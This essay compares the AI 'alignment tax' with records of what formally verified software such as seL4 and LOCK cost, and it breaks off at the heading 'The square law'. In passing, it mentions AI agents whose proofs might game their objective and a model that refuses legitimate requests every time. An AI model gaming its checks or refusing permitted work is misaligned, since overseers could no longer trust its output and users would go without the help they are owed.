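# What the Cost of Verified Software Tells Us About the Alignment Tax

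## What the alignment tax is, and why software costs are compared with it

An AI system that people can control, correct and stop may take more money or time to build, or perform worse, than one they cannot. AI safety researchers call this difference the alignment tax, where "alignment" means getting a system to act reliably as its operators intend. Nobody yet knows how large the tax will be for AI systems far more capable than today's. If it added 5% to the cost, most developers could absorb it. At 50%, a developer with rivals would be strongly tempted to skip it, and if the safe version cost ten times as much as the unsafe one, getting everyone to pay would probably take laws or treaties. Ordinary software may offer some guidance, because engineers have for decades built programs that come with a mathematical proof of correctness or an official safety certificate, and some of them recorded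 how much the extra work cost.

The idea of the tax goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a later talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, in which he credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano posted the slides that October as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates the published talk to 3 April 2020 in the reading list of its *alignment tax* entry, so later writers cite either 2019 or 2020.

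Christiano was describing a conflict between two things he wanted from an AI system: that it robustly try to do what he wants, and that it be competent. Where the two pull apart, the tax is, in his words, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, glossed it in a comment under the slides as the extra technical cost of safety, and pointed out that Christiano's diagram attaches the tax to alignment and not to competence. Work that only makes a system better at its job therefore does not count. (In practice the line blurs, since a chatbot that follows instructions is both easier to control and more useful.)

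Christiano saw two ways to respond. One is to pay the tax, either by persuading developers to accept it or by arranging things so that those who pay don't lose out to those who don't. The other is to reduce the tax through research, either by advancing kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. The entry on LessWrong, a forum where much writing on alignment first appears, also describes the two extremes. Nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system if there were no tax. At the maximum tax, an aligned system would lose all its performance, so developers would have to choose between deploying an unaligned system and deploying none.

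Machine-learning papers often use the term more narrowly, for the points that a model loses on standard tests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

Δ = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model after its initial training on text, and θ_safe is the same model after safety training. A model that scored 80 before and 77 after would have paid 3 points. Nothing in this formula depends on how safe the model became, so a developer could shrink the tax simply by doing less safety training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) closes that gap by measuring the lost capability at a fixed level of safety, and allows the loss to be expressed as the training compute it is worth. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) widens the term instead: it counts how complicated a safety technique is to implement alongside any loss of capability,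 on the reasoning that developers are likelier to adopt a technique when both are low.

### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, then head of the safety team at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model to one aligned well enough to release. Kokotajlo (2020) had made nearly the same distinctions in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asking whether a safe AI system could compete on performance, cost and date.

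The three can differ a lot for the same model. Leike's example is InstructGPT, the version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that the company trained to follow instructions. He guessed, with the caveat that the figure was rough, that developing it cost 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. It took about nine months, but by the time he wrote, his team could do the same job in three by reusing data and code. He did not expect the saving to last, because more capable models would at some point need different techniques.

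Leike proposed a formula for the performance tax that converts test scores into something closer to a monetary cost. Suppose the unaligned model performs at level Z on some capability and the aligned model performs at a lower level, Z′. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute (computing power used to answer, not to train) to reach Z, the alignment tax is T%.

Leike's first example is a model that always needs "best-of-2", which means it answers every question twice and keeps the better answer. This uses 200% of the original compute, so the tax is 100%. In his second example, the model needs best-of-4, but only on 10% of tasks, and he calculates the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%. A reader commenting under *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* gets 30% instead, because four answers on 10% of the tasks and one answer on the rest use 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the original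 compute.

Only the reader's calculation matches the first example. If a share f of tasks needs n answers in all, the extra compute is f × (n − 1), which gives 100% for two answers on every task and 30% for four answers on a tenth of them. Leike's 40% holds only if the four answers are in addition to a first one, as they would be if the model answered every task once, identified the tasks that had gone badly, and made four new attempts at each. The difference is small here, but it shows that the percentage can depend on what is counted. The formula also leaves out things such as the work of judging which answer is best, and it gives no finite number where extra attempts do not help, for instance with a model that refuses a legitimate request every time.

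How large a tax is tolerable depends on whether the AI system has to compete for customers. In a market where customers can switch suppliers easily, Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He gave the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he noted that this was only a correlation and that the products differed in other ways. AI systems that do alignment research don't need to win customers. If such research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a tax of 1,000% raises it only to 11%. Leike could therefore imagine accepting a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax on these systems, provided that the tax does not compound from one generation of models to the next. A delay would still be harmful, because alignment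 research has to keep up with the systems it is meant to make safe.

### Yudkowsky's proposition

Yudkowsky gave a numerical estimate of the time tax before the phrase existed, in a February 2017 page on the explanatory website Arbital titled *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) He wrote it for readers who accepted that a highly intelligent system need not have good goals but doubted that giving it good ones would add much development time.

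The proposition compares two projects that have similar computing resources and access to the same ideas and discoveries about AI capabilities. One tries to build an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its probability of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky proposes that the careful project will ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time than the careless one, or two years more, whichever is less.

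Serial time is calendar time, so the claim is about delay, not money or staffing. The careful project need not be safe by any normal engineering standard, since it could fail almost three times in four and still qualify. The clause "whichever is less" weakens the claim for long projects. If the careless project takes two years, the careful one must take at least three for the proposition to be true. If the careless project takes four years, both conditions require at least six. If it takes ten, the careful project needs at least twelve, an increase of only 20%.

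Yudkowsky supports the figure mainly with what he calls an outside view, an argument from how similar projects usually go. He lists properties that, in his experience, normally add at least 50% to development time when a project strongly needs them. They include safety of any kind, correct behavior in a new situation that no one can test in advance, reliable avoidance of a single catastrophic failure, and conformity to complicated details of what a user wants. An aligned AI would need most of the properties on his list.

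His comparisons come from all over engineering and beyond it: space probes that no one can repair after launch, rockets that must not explode, hospital equipment, nuclear plants set against coal plants, even surgeons, who work more slowly on people than they would on large plants of which they could afford to kill a tenth. Three comparisons come from software:

- For some projects NASA, the US space agency, has produced almost entirely bug-free code at 100 times the cost per line, with multiple reviews and organizational approval for every element of the system.
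- The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, had to keep their code more minimal than larger Linux projects do, and probably spent far more than 50% extra time per function point (a unit of what a program does for its users) on approving each element.
- An amateur who writes an encryption system and believes it secure puts in much less effort than the community of cryptographers does to make sure that a channel really is.

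He also wants readers to approach the question as they would a software project, and he suspects that people who expect a small tax are treating it as a futuristic scenario instead. He suggests asking a project manager whether a feature that touches every part of a program and has to work with high reliability the first time would add only 10% to the schedule. He gives several reasons why such features take longer: they require extra modules, properties that hold everywhere in the system, longer chains of approval, and deeper testing, and a careful team has to turn down quick solutions.

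Another reason to look at software does not depend on Yudkowsky's intuitions. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a blog post on the early measurements, observes that the real size of an alignment tax becomes clear only in retrospect, after the developers have found all their mistakes. Nobody has that hindsight about superhuman AI, but some people have it about operating systems, compilers and flight software.

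### What it means to verify a program

The most demanding kind of assured software is software with a formal proof. The idea fits into a few lines. Here is a program that should return the larger of two whole numbers:

```
larger(a, b):
    if a > b: return a
    else: return b
```

A programmer would normally test it by trying some pairs of numbers, because trying them all would take too long. If each number is 32 bits long, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, about 18 billion billion, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need nearly 600 years.

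Formal verification replaces the trials with a proof. It starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. This program's specification has three conditions: the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of the two. The proof has two cases. If a is greater than b, the program returns a, which meets all three conditions. Otherwise b is at least as large as a, and the program returns b, which also meets them. The two cases cover every pair of numbers, so the program is correct for every input.

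The extra work provides that coverage, and the benefit can show up in practice. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes how other researchers used Csmith, an automatic test generator, to test several compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers, but none in the verified parts of CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof.

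Without the third condition, though, the specification would be wrong. A program that ignored both inputs and always returned the largest number the machine can hold would provably satisfy the other two. *ProofStudio* (2026) uses the standard terms, in which verification establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions and validation checks whether the statement captures what people wanted. A proof provides only verification, so people who write specifications also test them. For a program that decides whether a piece of text fits a pattern, Ringer and colleagues suggest proving that the definition of "fits" accepts some examples that should fit and rejects some that should not.

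The proof for a program longer than a few lines is too long and tedious for anyone to check reliably by eye, so engineers write it in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. A small component, the kernel, checks each step against the rules of logic. The rest of the proof assistant is large and complex and may contain errors, but *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) explains that these do little harm, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that faulty automation produces. The kernel also rejects invalid proofs from AI models, but it does not protect against wrong definitions. If "multiplication" is defined in the proof assistant as some other operation, a theorem that x times y equals y times x proves nothing about multiplication.

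The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what people take it to mean. Suppose the programmer of the small program had compared the two numbers by subtraction, returning a whenever a − b is greater than zero. This is just as correct for mathematical integers, and the proof goes through. But the proof assumes that numbers can be any size, and the program can fail on a processor whose 32-bit arithmetic wraps around when a result is too large. If a is two billion and b is minus two billion, the difference of four billion does not fit, so the processor computes about minus 295 million and the program returns b, the smaller number.

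In real projects the list is long. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, wrote all the code and proofs. The designers assumed that any of this output might be wrong or might game its objective. They still trust Isabelle's kernel, its tool for turning definitions into executable code, two compilers, the routines that read input files and print verdicts, and the people who reviewed the specifications. They write that they can test a specification against the behavior of existing programs but cannot prove that it is the right one.

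The trusted base affects the cost of verification because nobody pays to prove what a project merely trusts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for a branch of cryptography, warns that the base varies with both the system and the method, and that two verified results can rest on very different assumptions. Avigad and colleagues, for example, proved the parts of their system where subtle errors were most likely and assumed that some surrounding code was correct. This is a sensible use of effort, but it means that two teams can both report the cost of "a verified system" when their proofs provide quite different amounts of certainty.

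Much safety-critical software has no such proof and is certified instead. An authority, such as an aviation regulator, approves a product after finding that both the product and its development process meet a written standard. The evidence is mostly tests, reviews and documents. Standards often define several assurance levels, which set how much evidence the makers must supply, and reserve the highest for software whose failure could kill people. For any one property, a certificate generally gives a weaker guarantee than a proof.

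### The cost multiplier

We can compare such different projects by their cost multiplier. This is the cost of the assured system divided by the cost of a baseline, a comparable system built without the assurance work. A multiplier of 1.5 means the assured system cost 50% more, which is a tax of 50%. A multiplier of 10 is a tax of 900%.

The hard part of the division is choosing the two numbers. Suppose a team builds a verified file system. Programming takes 2 person-years (a person-year is one person's work for a year) and the proofs take 6. The team also spends 4 person-years on research and on proof tools that later projects can reuse. The assured system takes 8 person-years, or 12 if we count the research and tools. There are at least three candidates for the baseline.

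| Baseline (invented figures) | Cost of baseline | Multiplier without tools and research (8 person-years) | Multiplier with tools and research (12 person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick version, lightly tested | 2 person-years | 4 | 6 |
| Careful version, reviewed and well tested | 4 person-years | 2 | 3 |
| Version certified by conventional methods | 8 person-years | 1 | 1.5 |

Although this project's costs are known exactly, the multiplier ranges from one, meaning no extra cost, to six. All six figures are correct. The top row shows what verification adds to the cost of sloppy work, while the bottom row is the relevant one for an aircraft maker who needs a certificate anyway. Which column applies depends on whether the project is the first of its kind. If four projects share the tools equally, each bears 1 person-year of the tools' cost, and the multiplier against the careful version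 is 2.25.

A multiplier in person-years also doesn't translate directly into Yudkowsky's serial time. Four people would need one year for the careful version and three years for the verified one with its tools. Twelve people could finish the verified one in a year if the work divided up perfectly, which it seldom does.

Both choices also arise when the assured system is an AI model. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which studies how much performance models lose to safety training in different languages, compares each safety-trained model with the same model before that training. Otherwise, a model's weak grasp of a language could be mistaken for an effect of safety training. That baseline suits the question, but a customer might choose another one. Leike noted that pretrained models are hard to use because they are not trying to help anybody, and that people on average preferred the answers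 of a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Measured by those preferences, the tax was negative. He treated finding an alignment method that works for models of any capability as a one-off development cost, and excluded it from the tax on today's models because they do not need such a method.

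## Project records: what verified systems cost when people wrote the proofs

The invented file system in the last section had a multiplier of one to six, depending on which figures were divided. The best-documented real project, seL4, has the same problem in a worse form. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, built it and in July 2009 finished proving that its code does what its specification describes. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that autonomous military aircraft and commercial electric cars have since used it. The team published its costs several times, and a reader can calculate a multiplier of 2 or 10 from those figures.

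### What the seL4 team proved and what it assumed

The team described the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification describes what each operation does, and a more detailed design, which the team derived from a prototype written in Haskell, describes how. The third level is the C code itself. The proof, in Isabelle, shows first that the design allows everything the C code can do, and then that the specification allows everything the design can do. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* lists some consequences, including that the kernel never writes past the end of a buffer, follows a null pointer or leaks memory.

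The trusted base was still large in 2009. The team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the kernel's assembly code, the code that starts the machine and the instructions that manage the processor's caches were correct. Later work took the compiler off this list by checking the machine code directly. The proof also doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets by timing how long operations take. *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group that did the work, puts the verified part at 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof is 200,000 lines long.

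Tests and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. None of the 144 was deep, because the team had already corrected the design during the first step of the proof. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the design or places where someone had forgotten to update the code, but such simple mistakes could often crash the kernel or open a security hole.

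### Where the person-years went

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) gives the fullest account of the costs. Most of its figures up to 2009 are rough, conservative estimates, because the team recorded everyone's weekly effort only for some of the later work.

| Work on seL4 up to the 2009 proof | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel: design, Haskell prototype, C code | 2.2 |
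| Proof tools, libraries and language frameworks | 9 |
| Specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the design meets the specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code meets the design | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Translating the prototype into C took two person-months, and proving the translation correct took three person-years. The other proof step, showing that the design matches the specification, took 8 person-years. The team spent 80% of that effort proving invariants, which are facts that must hold before and after every operation, and only 20% showing the correspondence itself. One invariant from a later version is that every thread in the queue of threads waiting to run is able to run. Every operation in the kernel must preserve this, whether or not it touches the queue.

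The other published totals are mostly consistent with this table. *Proof Statistics* gives about 25 person-years for design, documentation, code and proof together. Klein gives the same 25 for verification alone, and says that it includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. About 12 of the 25 went into verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest went into tools. Heiser and colleagues were evidently still quoting that 12 in 2025, as "non-recurring engineering". The figure of under 10 is a forecast. With the tools already built, the team expected a similar kernel to take 8 person-years, 6 to verify and 2 to build.

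The costs per line are more confusing, because the accounts differ in both the work they count and the assumed cost of a person-year. Klein's account gives $700 a line for 25 person-years, and under $350 for the 12 that exclude the tools. The 2014 account gives $362 for 22.7 person-years, including the tools. The two figures near $350 agree only because the assumed cost of a person-year fell. If both accounts divided by 8,700 lines, that cost was about $244,000 in Klein's account and about $139,000 in the later paper.

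Even the group seems to have confused the cost with tools and the cost without them. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post by a member of the team, gives a cost of less than $400 a line and says this excludes the one-off investment in tools, but the paper it cites included that investment. Without the tools, the work comes to 13.7 person-years, or about $218 a line at the later rate.

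*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper from General Dynamics, a defense company with its own kernel business, estimated that repeating the project would cost around $200 a line and called this comparable to the cost of low-assurance software. The paper's own source gives a lower price, $127, but calls that twice the cost of ordinary engineering. At that rate an ordinary kernel would cost about $64 a line, so $200 would be about three times as much. All of these prices are well below the $1,000 a line that people in the industry quote for high-grade security certification, the comparison the team usually preferred.

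### Nine multipliers from one kernel

The accounts include three baselines for the effort of building such a kernel without a proof. The seL4 team spent 2.2 person-years on the kernel, not counting the proof. SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from the length of the code, gives 4 person-years for a conventional kernel of seL4's size. A team in Karlsruhe spent about 6 person-years on Pistachio, an unverified microkernel of the same family, after building an earlier kernel for practice.

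| What counts as the cost of seL4 | Against its own code (2.2) | Against the SLOCCount estimate (4) | Against Pistachio (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, tools included (22.7 person-years) | 10.3 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Everything except tools (13.7) | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Forecast for a repeat (8) | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The multipliers people quote come from different cells of this table. The claim that verified software costs only twice as much as ordinary software comes from the middle cell of the bottom row, which divides a forecast by an estimate. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) puts the cost of verification at about five times that of good conventional engineering. The paper doesn't show the division, but the proof alone took 20.5 person-years, which is 5.1 times the SLOCCount figure. The blog post's "2–3" against Pistachio fits the middle cell of the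 right-hand column.

A multiplier of 25 is also in circulation, from a 2012 article that compared seL4 with a system that gets no verification, testing or quality control. Toby (2015), a member of the NICTA team writing on the seL4 mailing list, guessed that the writer had taken the figure of 25 person-years then in common use and divided it by one person-year, roughly what the computer scientist Andrew Tanenbaum had once suggested for writing a small kernel. Toby thought that comparing verified software with "rubbish" was meaningless, and asked people to use the 2014 paper.

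The kernel took 2.2 person-years to develop, but its C code still had 144 undiscovered bugs. A conventional team that wanted to ship it would have kept testing and fixing it. Some of the proof effort therefore replaced work that any careful developer has to do, so the figure of 10.3 overstates what the proof added.

The blog post argues that the Pistachio column overstates the extra effort seL4 took, because the Karlsruhe team experimented less with its kernel's design and Pistachio's 6 person-years leave out years of later bug-hunting. But writing Pistachio took nearly three times as much effort as writing seL4, not counting the proof. The NICTA team credits its Haskell prototype with a large saving. If that is right, an unverified seL4 written in the same way would have taken less effort than Pistachio, and dividing by Pistachio's 6 person-years makes the proof look like less work than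 it was.

The top row applies to someone about to verify a new kind of system, since the tools will not exist yet. It gives a multiplier of roughly 4 to 6 with a reasonable baseline. The lower rows apply to a team that already has the tools and has done the job before.

Yudkowsky's proposition concerns calendar time, which increased less than effort did. Design and proof began in April 2005. The team had written the C code by about November 2007, according to the project's file history, and completed the proof in July 2009. The code therefore took 31 months and the completed proof took 51, about 65% longer. The delay was short compared with the effort because two teams worked in parallel, with the verifiers starting on the design before any C code existed. The 31 months are an imperfect baseline, though, because the kernel team kept revising its design as the proof exposed faults.

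The effort also depends on how much one wants to prove. After 2009 the team added a proof of integrity, meaning that no program can change data without permission. This took only 7.4 person-months, because the team could reason about the short specification and the existing proof extended the result to the code. Confidentiality, meaning that no program can read or infer another's data without permission, took 40.7 person-months. Nearly half of that went into specifying some kernel choices that had been left open and repairing the correctness proof. Even so, the team estimated that proving confidentiality directly about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

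These and the other later proofs bring the total to 31.2 person-years. The survey *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) lists this figure for seL4. Dividing it by 2.2 would give another multiplier, 14.

### LOCK: audited hours and a lower figure

LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel, is an older project with much better records and a much lower multiplier. The US National Computer Security Center commissioned it in 1987. The center wanted an operating system that could handle secret and unclassified data on one machine without leaks, and so reach A1, the top grade in the government's security criteria. The basic rule is that a program working at the secret level may read unclassified files but never write to them, because it could copy secrets into them.

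*Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) breaks down the hours that developers spent on one such system from 1987 to 1992. The developers were government contractors, so they had to book their hours to more than 300 separate tasks in a timekeeping system that federal auditors reviewed. Designing, writing and unit-testing the security-critical software took 64,448 hours. Formal assurance, which covers the formal specifications, the proofs and matching the specifications to code, took another 37,581 hours, adding 58%.

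Measured against all the software work, the increase is only 26%, including a separate review that the government required for the encryption software. Smith points out that 58% is too high, because the baseline leaves out the planning, integration and system testing that the critical software also needed. The records do not show how those hours were split between the parts of the system. If all of them belonged to the critical software, formal assurance would have added 29%, so the true figure is between 29% and 58%.

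LOCK's formal work took 37,581 hours, or about 21 person-years at 1,800 hours a year, almost the same as the seL4 proof. LOCK's multiplier is lower because there was much more software to write. Its critical software ran to 115,887 lines, some 13 times the size of seL4, and took about 36 person-years to write, so the formal work was a much smaller share of the total effort.

The LOCK project also produced a weaker result. Its team proved that the design enforced the security rule but proved nothing about the code, because the specifications at that level were too complex for the proof software of the late 1980s. People matched specification to code by hand, but only for the data structures and two of the system's services. LOCK never completed its A1 evaluation. Secure Computing, the small company that had taken over the project, could not risk what the evaluators might ask for, so it gave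 customers the documents instead.

Formal assurance used 47% of the hours that Smith counts as assurance effort and found 68% of the flaws that the team detected in the mechanisms for keeping security levels apart. Integration and testing used 34% of the hours and found 11% of the flaws. These figures understate how effective testing can be, since the project gave it low priority. A later team found numerous flaws in the same mechanisms when it wrote systematic tests of access between security levels.

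That later team was building a product. By 1991 offices had replaced shared computers and terminals with networked PCs, and LOCK was, in Smith's phrase, "a solution looking for a problem". The company turned it into the Standard Mail Guard, which passes e-mail between secret and unclassified military networks. Of all the flaws that people detected during this work, only 14% were of a kind that formal assurance could have found. (The formal assurance team accounted for 19%, so it evidently found some by other means.)

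The drop from 68% to 14% comes partly from what Smith counted. The 68% is a share of the flaws in the one mechanism that the proofs covered, while the 14% is a share of all flaws in a product that also had to run for weeks without crashing. But the proofs also no longer matched what the system did. A mail guard has to send some messages from the secret side to the unclassified side, which the security rule forbids, so the guard's software bypassed the rule. The proof was still valid, but it exempted the software that did the guard's main job. Smith writes that this made the formal analysis irrelevant until later releases extended the specification to cover how the guard should behave.

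The proofs also affected LOCK's schedule, which a percentage of hours does not show. Management knew that long delays could get the project canceled, so the mathematicians worked in parallel with the programmers and finished their proofs after the coding was essentially done. The flaws that the proofs exposed then needed larger changes than those found by testing. In *TCSEC*, a talk looking back on the government's criteria, Smith (2013) said that the next effort, a set of Linux access controls called SELinux, abandoned formal assurance altogether.

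### Verified systems without an unverified twin

Most projects report how much effort the verified system took, but not how much it would have taken without the proofs. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler in which Csmith found no bugs in the verified parts. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy 2009) puts the overall effort on the back end, which turns a simple intermediate language into machine instructions, at about 2 person-years. The compiler itself makes up 14% of the 37,000 lines of Rocq, so the verification is about six times the size of the program.

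Nothing in the paper supports reading this as a sevenfold increase in effort. Lines of proof and lines of compiler need not take the same time to write, and Leroy wrote the compiler in the proof assistant's own language from the start, so there was never an ordinary version to compare it with. The total of 2 person-years is far below seL4's 22.7, partly because the project did not have to prove everything. For some hard tasks, such as deciding which values to keep in the processor's registers, CompCert uses unverified code to propose an answer and a verified checker to accept or reject it. Leroy also reports that adapting the back end and its proof to a second type of processor took about three weeks, plus three more to reorganize the proof for future adaptations.

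Highly automated tools add even less work, at least when measured in lines. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer states what each piece of code requires and guarantees, and an automatic prover tries to prove that the code meets those guarantees. For *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment*, Faria and Abreu (2023) wrote ten textbook programs this way and found an overall ratio of 1.14 lines of specification and proof to each line of code and tests. If every line took the same effort, verification would multiply the total effort by 2.14.

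The ratio varied widely around the average. It was 0.27 for integer division and below 1 for seven of the ten programs, but it reached 3.11 for topological sorting (putting tasks in an order that respects which must come first) and 4.31 for finding a route that uses every connection in a network exactly once. The core of the topological sorting algorithm fits in six lines, but its proof needed seven auxiliary theorems. Even a short program can depend on a mathematical fact that is hard to prove.

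Faria and Abreu believe that, with training, specification and proof could take about as much effort as design, coding and testing. This is an opinion, and they do not claim to have measured effort. They already knew the algorithms but often had to discover how to prove them, so timing themselves would have made proof look unusually slow. Their largest program had 223 lines, including proofs.

The seL4 group tried to reduce its proof work with Cogent, a restricted programming language. In *COGENT*, Amani, Hixon and colleagues describe a compiler that translates a Cogent program into C and produces a proof that the translation is correct. People then only have to prove the upper step, from the specification to the Cogent program. For seL4, they had also proved the lower step, to C, by hand, which took 3 person-years.

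The test case was BilbyFS, a file system for flash memory. The group verified two of its operations, sync (which writes pending changes to storage) and iget (which looks up a file's record). *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* reports an effort of 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, against 1.4 for seL4. The two operations took 500 lines of Cogent and 7,500 lines of proof. Part of the saving came from the file system's modular design rather than the language, and small pieces of code tend to need less effort per line because proof effort grows faster than code size. The generated code put about twice the load on the processor. No one reported how much effort an unverified BilbyFS would have taken, so the figures show that verification came to need less effort, but not how many times more effort a verified system takes than an unverified one.

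Concurrent systems are harder to reason about because several processors can change the same data at once. Huang and colleagues list 1 person-year of effort for mCertiKOS, a small verified kernel, and 2 for mC2, a version that handles concurrency. They also list 3 for Ironclad Apps, a set of secure network applications. Their main table gives effort figures for 24 of its 32 systems, but it has no column for the effort an unverified version would have taken.

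### The records side by side

| System | Property proved | Baseline | What is counted | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, first time | C code meets its specification | Its own code, without the proof | Person-years, tools included | 10.3 |
| seL4, first time | Same | SLOCCount estimate | Same | 5.7 |
| seL4, first time | Same | Pistachio | Person-years, without tools | 2.3 |
| seL4, repeated | Same | SLOCCount estimate | Forecast person-years | 2.0 |
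| LOCK, critical software | Design keeps security levels apart | Same software without formal assurance | Audited hours for design, coding, unit tests and formal work | 1.58 |
| LOCK, all software | Same, plus a review of the encryption | Same software without either | Audited hours for all software work | 1.26 |
| CompCert back end | Compiled program behaves like its source | None | 2 person-years | Unknown |
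| Ten Dafny programs | Code meets its stated conditions | Code and tests | Lines, not effort | 2.14 (0.27 to 4.31 extra lines per ordinary line) |
| BilbyFS, two operations | Code meets its specification | None | 0.6 person-years per thousand lines | Unknown |
| mC2 | Correct and secure behavior | None | 2 person-years | Unknown |

LOCK is the only system here whose baseline comes from audited time records, but it also has the weakest proof, so the table doesn't show that 1.58 is a realistic ratio for proving code correct. Among the systems whose code was proved correct, only seL4 has effort figures for both the numerator and the denominator, and they come from one team working on one kernel.

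### Who gets into the records

Almost every entry is a success. Huang and colleagues included only systems that had been both verified and deployed, which was right for their purpose but excludes projects that ran out of money. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* mentions UCLA Secure Unix, a 1970s project that spent 5 person-years and finished 90% of its specification but only 20% of the proofs about its code. Smith names four other systems whose makers attempted the A1 grade, and one of them, from Digital Equipment Corporation, never completed the evaluation. A project that stops at 20% has spent money without producing a verified system, so it has no multiplier and is left out of any average.

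The surviving projects are small, and 13 of the 24 effort figures in the survey are 2 person-years or less. After seL4, Klein thought that proving the full correctness of systems with millions of lines was infeasible for now, and suggested verifying a small trusted part that confines the rest. The verifiers could also change the system to make the proof easier. The seL4 team made 54 changes to the C code only for this reason, and many more to the design. A team that has to verify existing code as it stands cannot do this.

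Some biases make the seL4 figures too high as estimates for other projects. Klein considered microkernels hard to verify for their size because their parts depend on one another so closely, and he expected application software to be easier per line. The seL4 team also had to invent many of its tools, so its first-time figures are higher than a later team would face.

The staff were also unusual. Specialists in proof and in kernel design did the work on seL4, and Faria and Abreu had used formal tools for years before they tried Dafny. None of these records shows what ordinary programmers would need, or how specialists' pay would change if many companies wanted to hire them at once.

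Most of the people who report the costs also believe in the method, so their forecasts should be discounted somewhat. The forecast in the 2016 blog post on Cogent was that the remaining gap between verified and ordinary software would close within a few years. In 2025 Heiser and colleagues, from the same research community, presented a new operating system built on seL4. They judged seL4's cost per line too high for most systems and postponed verifying the new one.

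No team in these projects built the same system both with and without proofs, so the baselines are estimates, another team's product, or a share of the project's own hours that someone later classified as ordinary work.

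## Statistical studies: how proof effort grows with size and change

A multiplier from a small system would apply to a large one only if proof effort grew at the same rate as programming effort. The project records already suggest that it doesn't. The formal work on LOCK took about as much effort as the proof of seL4, although LOCK's software was far longer. The seL4 team was unusually well placed to study what proof effort depends on, because it kept the full history of its proofs, which had grown to more than 600,000 lines by 2017. Three studies it published between 2013 and 2015 together suggest that effort grows roughly with the square of the size of what a team sets out to prove, in which case the multiplier rises with size.

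### Lines of proof and weeks of work

Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for Proof Engineering*, compared size with effort for nine pieces of work on seL4, six of them proofs and three of them specifications. They reconstructed much of the effort by hand from file histories, meeting notes and progress reports. A straight line fits the results:

effort in person-weeks = 9.98 + 3.35 × thousands of lines

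Each piece of work therefore had about ten weeks of overhead, after which one person finished about 300 lines a week. The sizes and efforts below come from data reproduced in *Proof Engineering*, a talk by Klein, Matichuk and colleagues (2015). The last column gives the formula's result for each size.

| Piece of work | Thousands of lines | Person-weeks spent | Person-weeks by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
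| Proof that the design meets the specification | 96.6 | 368 | 334 |
| Proof that the C code meets the design | 53.3 | 138 | 189 |
| Confidentiality proof | 27.1 | 76 | 101 |
| Proof linking the specification to a model of access rights | 20.4 | 66 | 78 |
| Integrity proof | 7.1 | 29 | 34 |
| Design-level specification | 6.0 | 92 | 30 |
| Abstract specification | 4.9 | 15 | 26 |
| Model of access rights | 2.1 | 28 | 17 |
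| Proof about access-rights policy | 0.9 | 11 | 13 |

The line accounts for 91% of the variation in effort (R² = 0.914). An R² that high is not hard to get with nine points, one of them nearly twice the size of the next, and single predictions can be far off. The worst prediction is for the design-level specification, which took three times the predicted effort, but its 92 weeks include programming the Haskell prototype. The team also looked at 24 contributions by individuals to five of the projects and found a similar fit (R² = 0.93). Years of experience made no detectable difference, perhaps because everyone in the sample was already a specialist.

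The formula is hard to use for estimates because nobody knows how many lines a proof will have until it is finished. A manager who has to quote a price needs something that can be measured earlier.

### The square law

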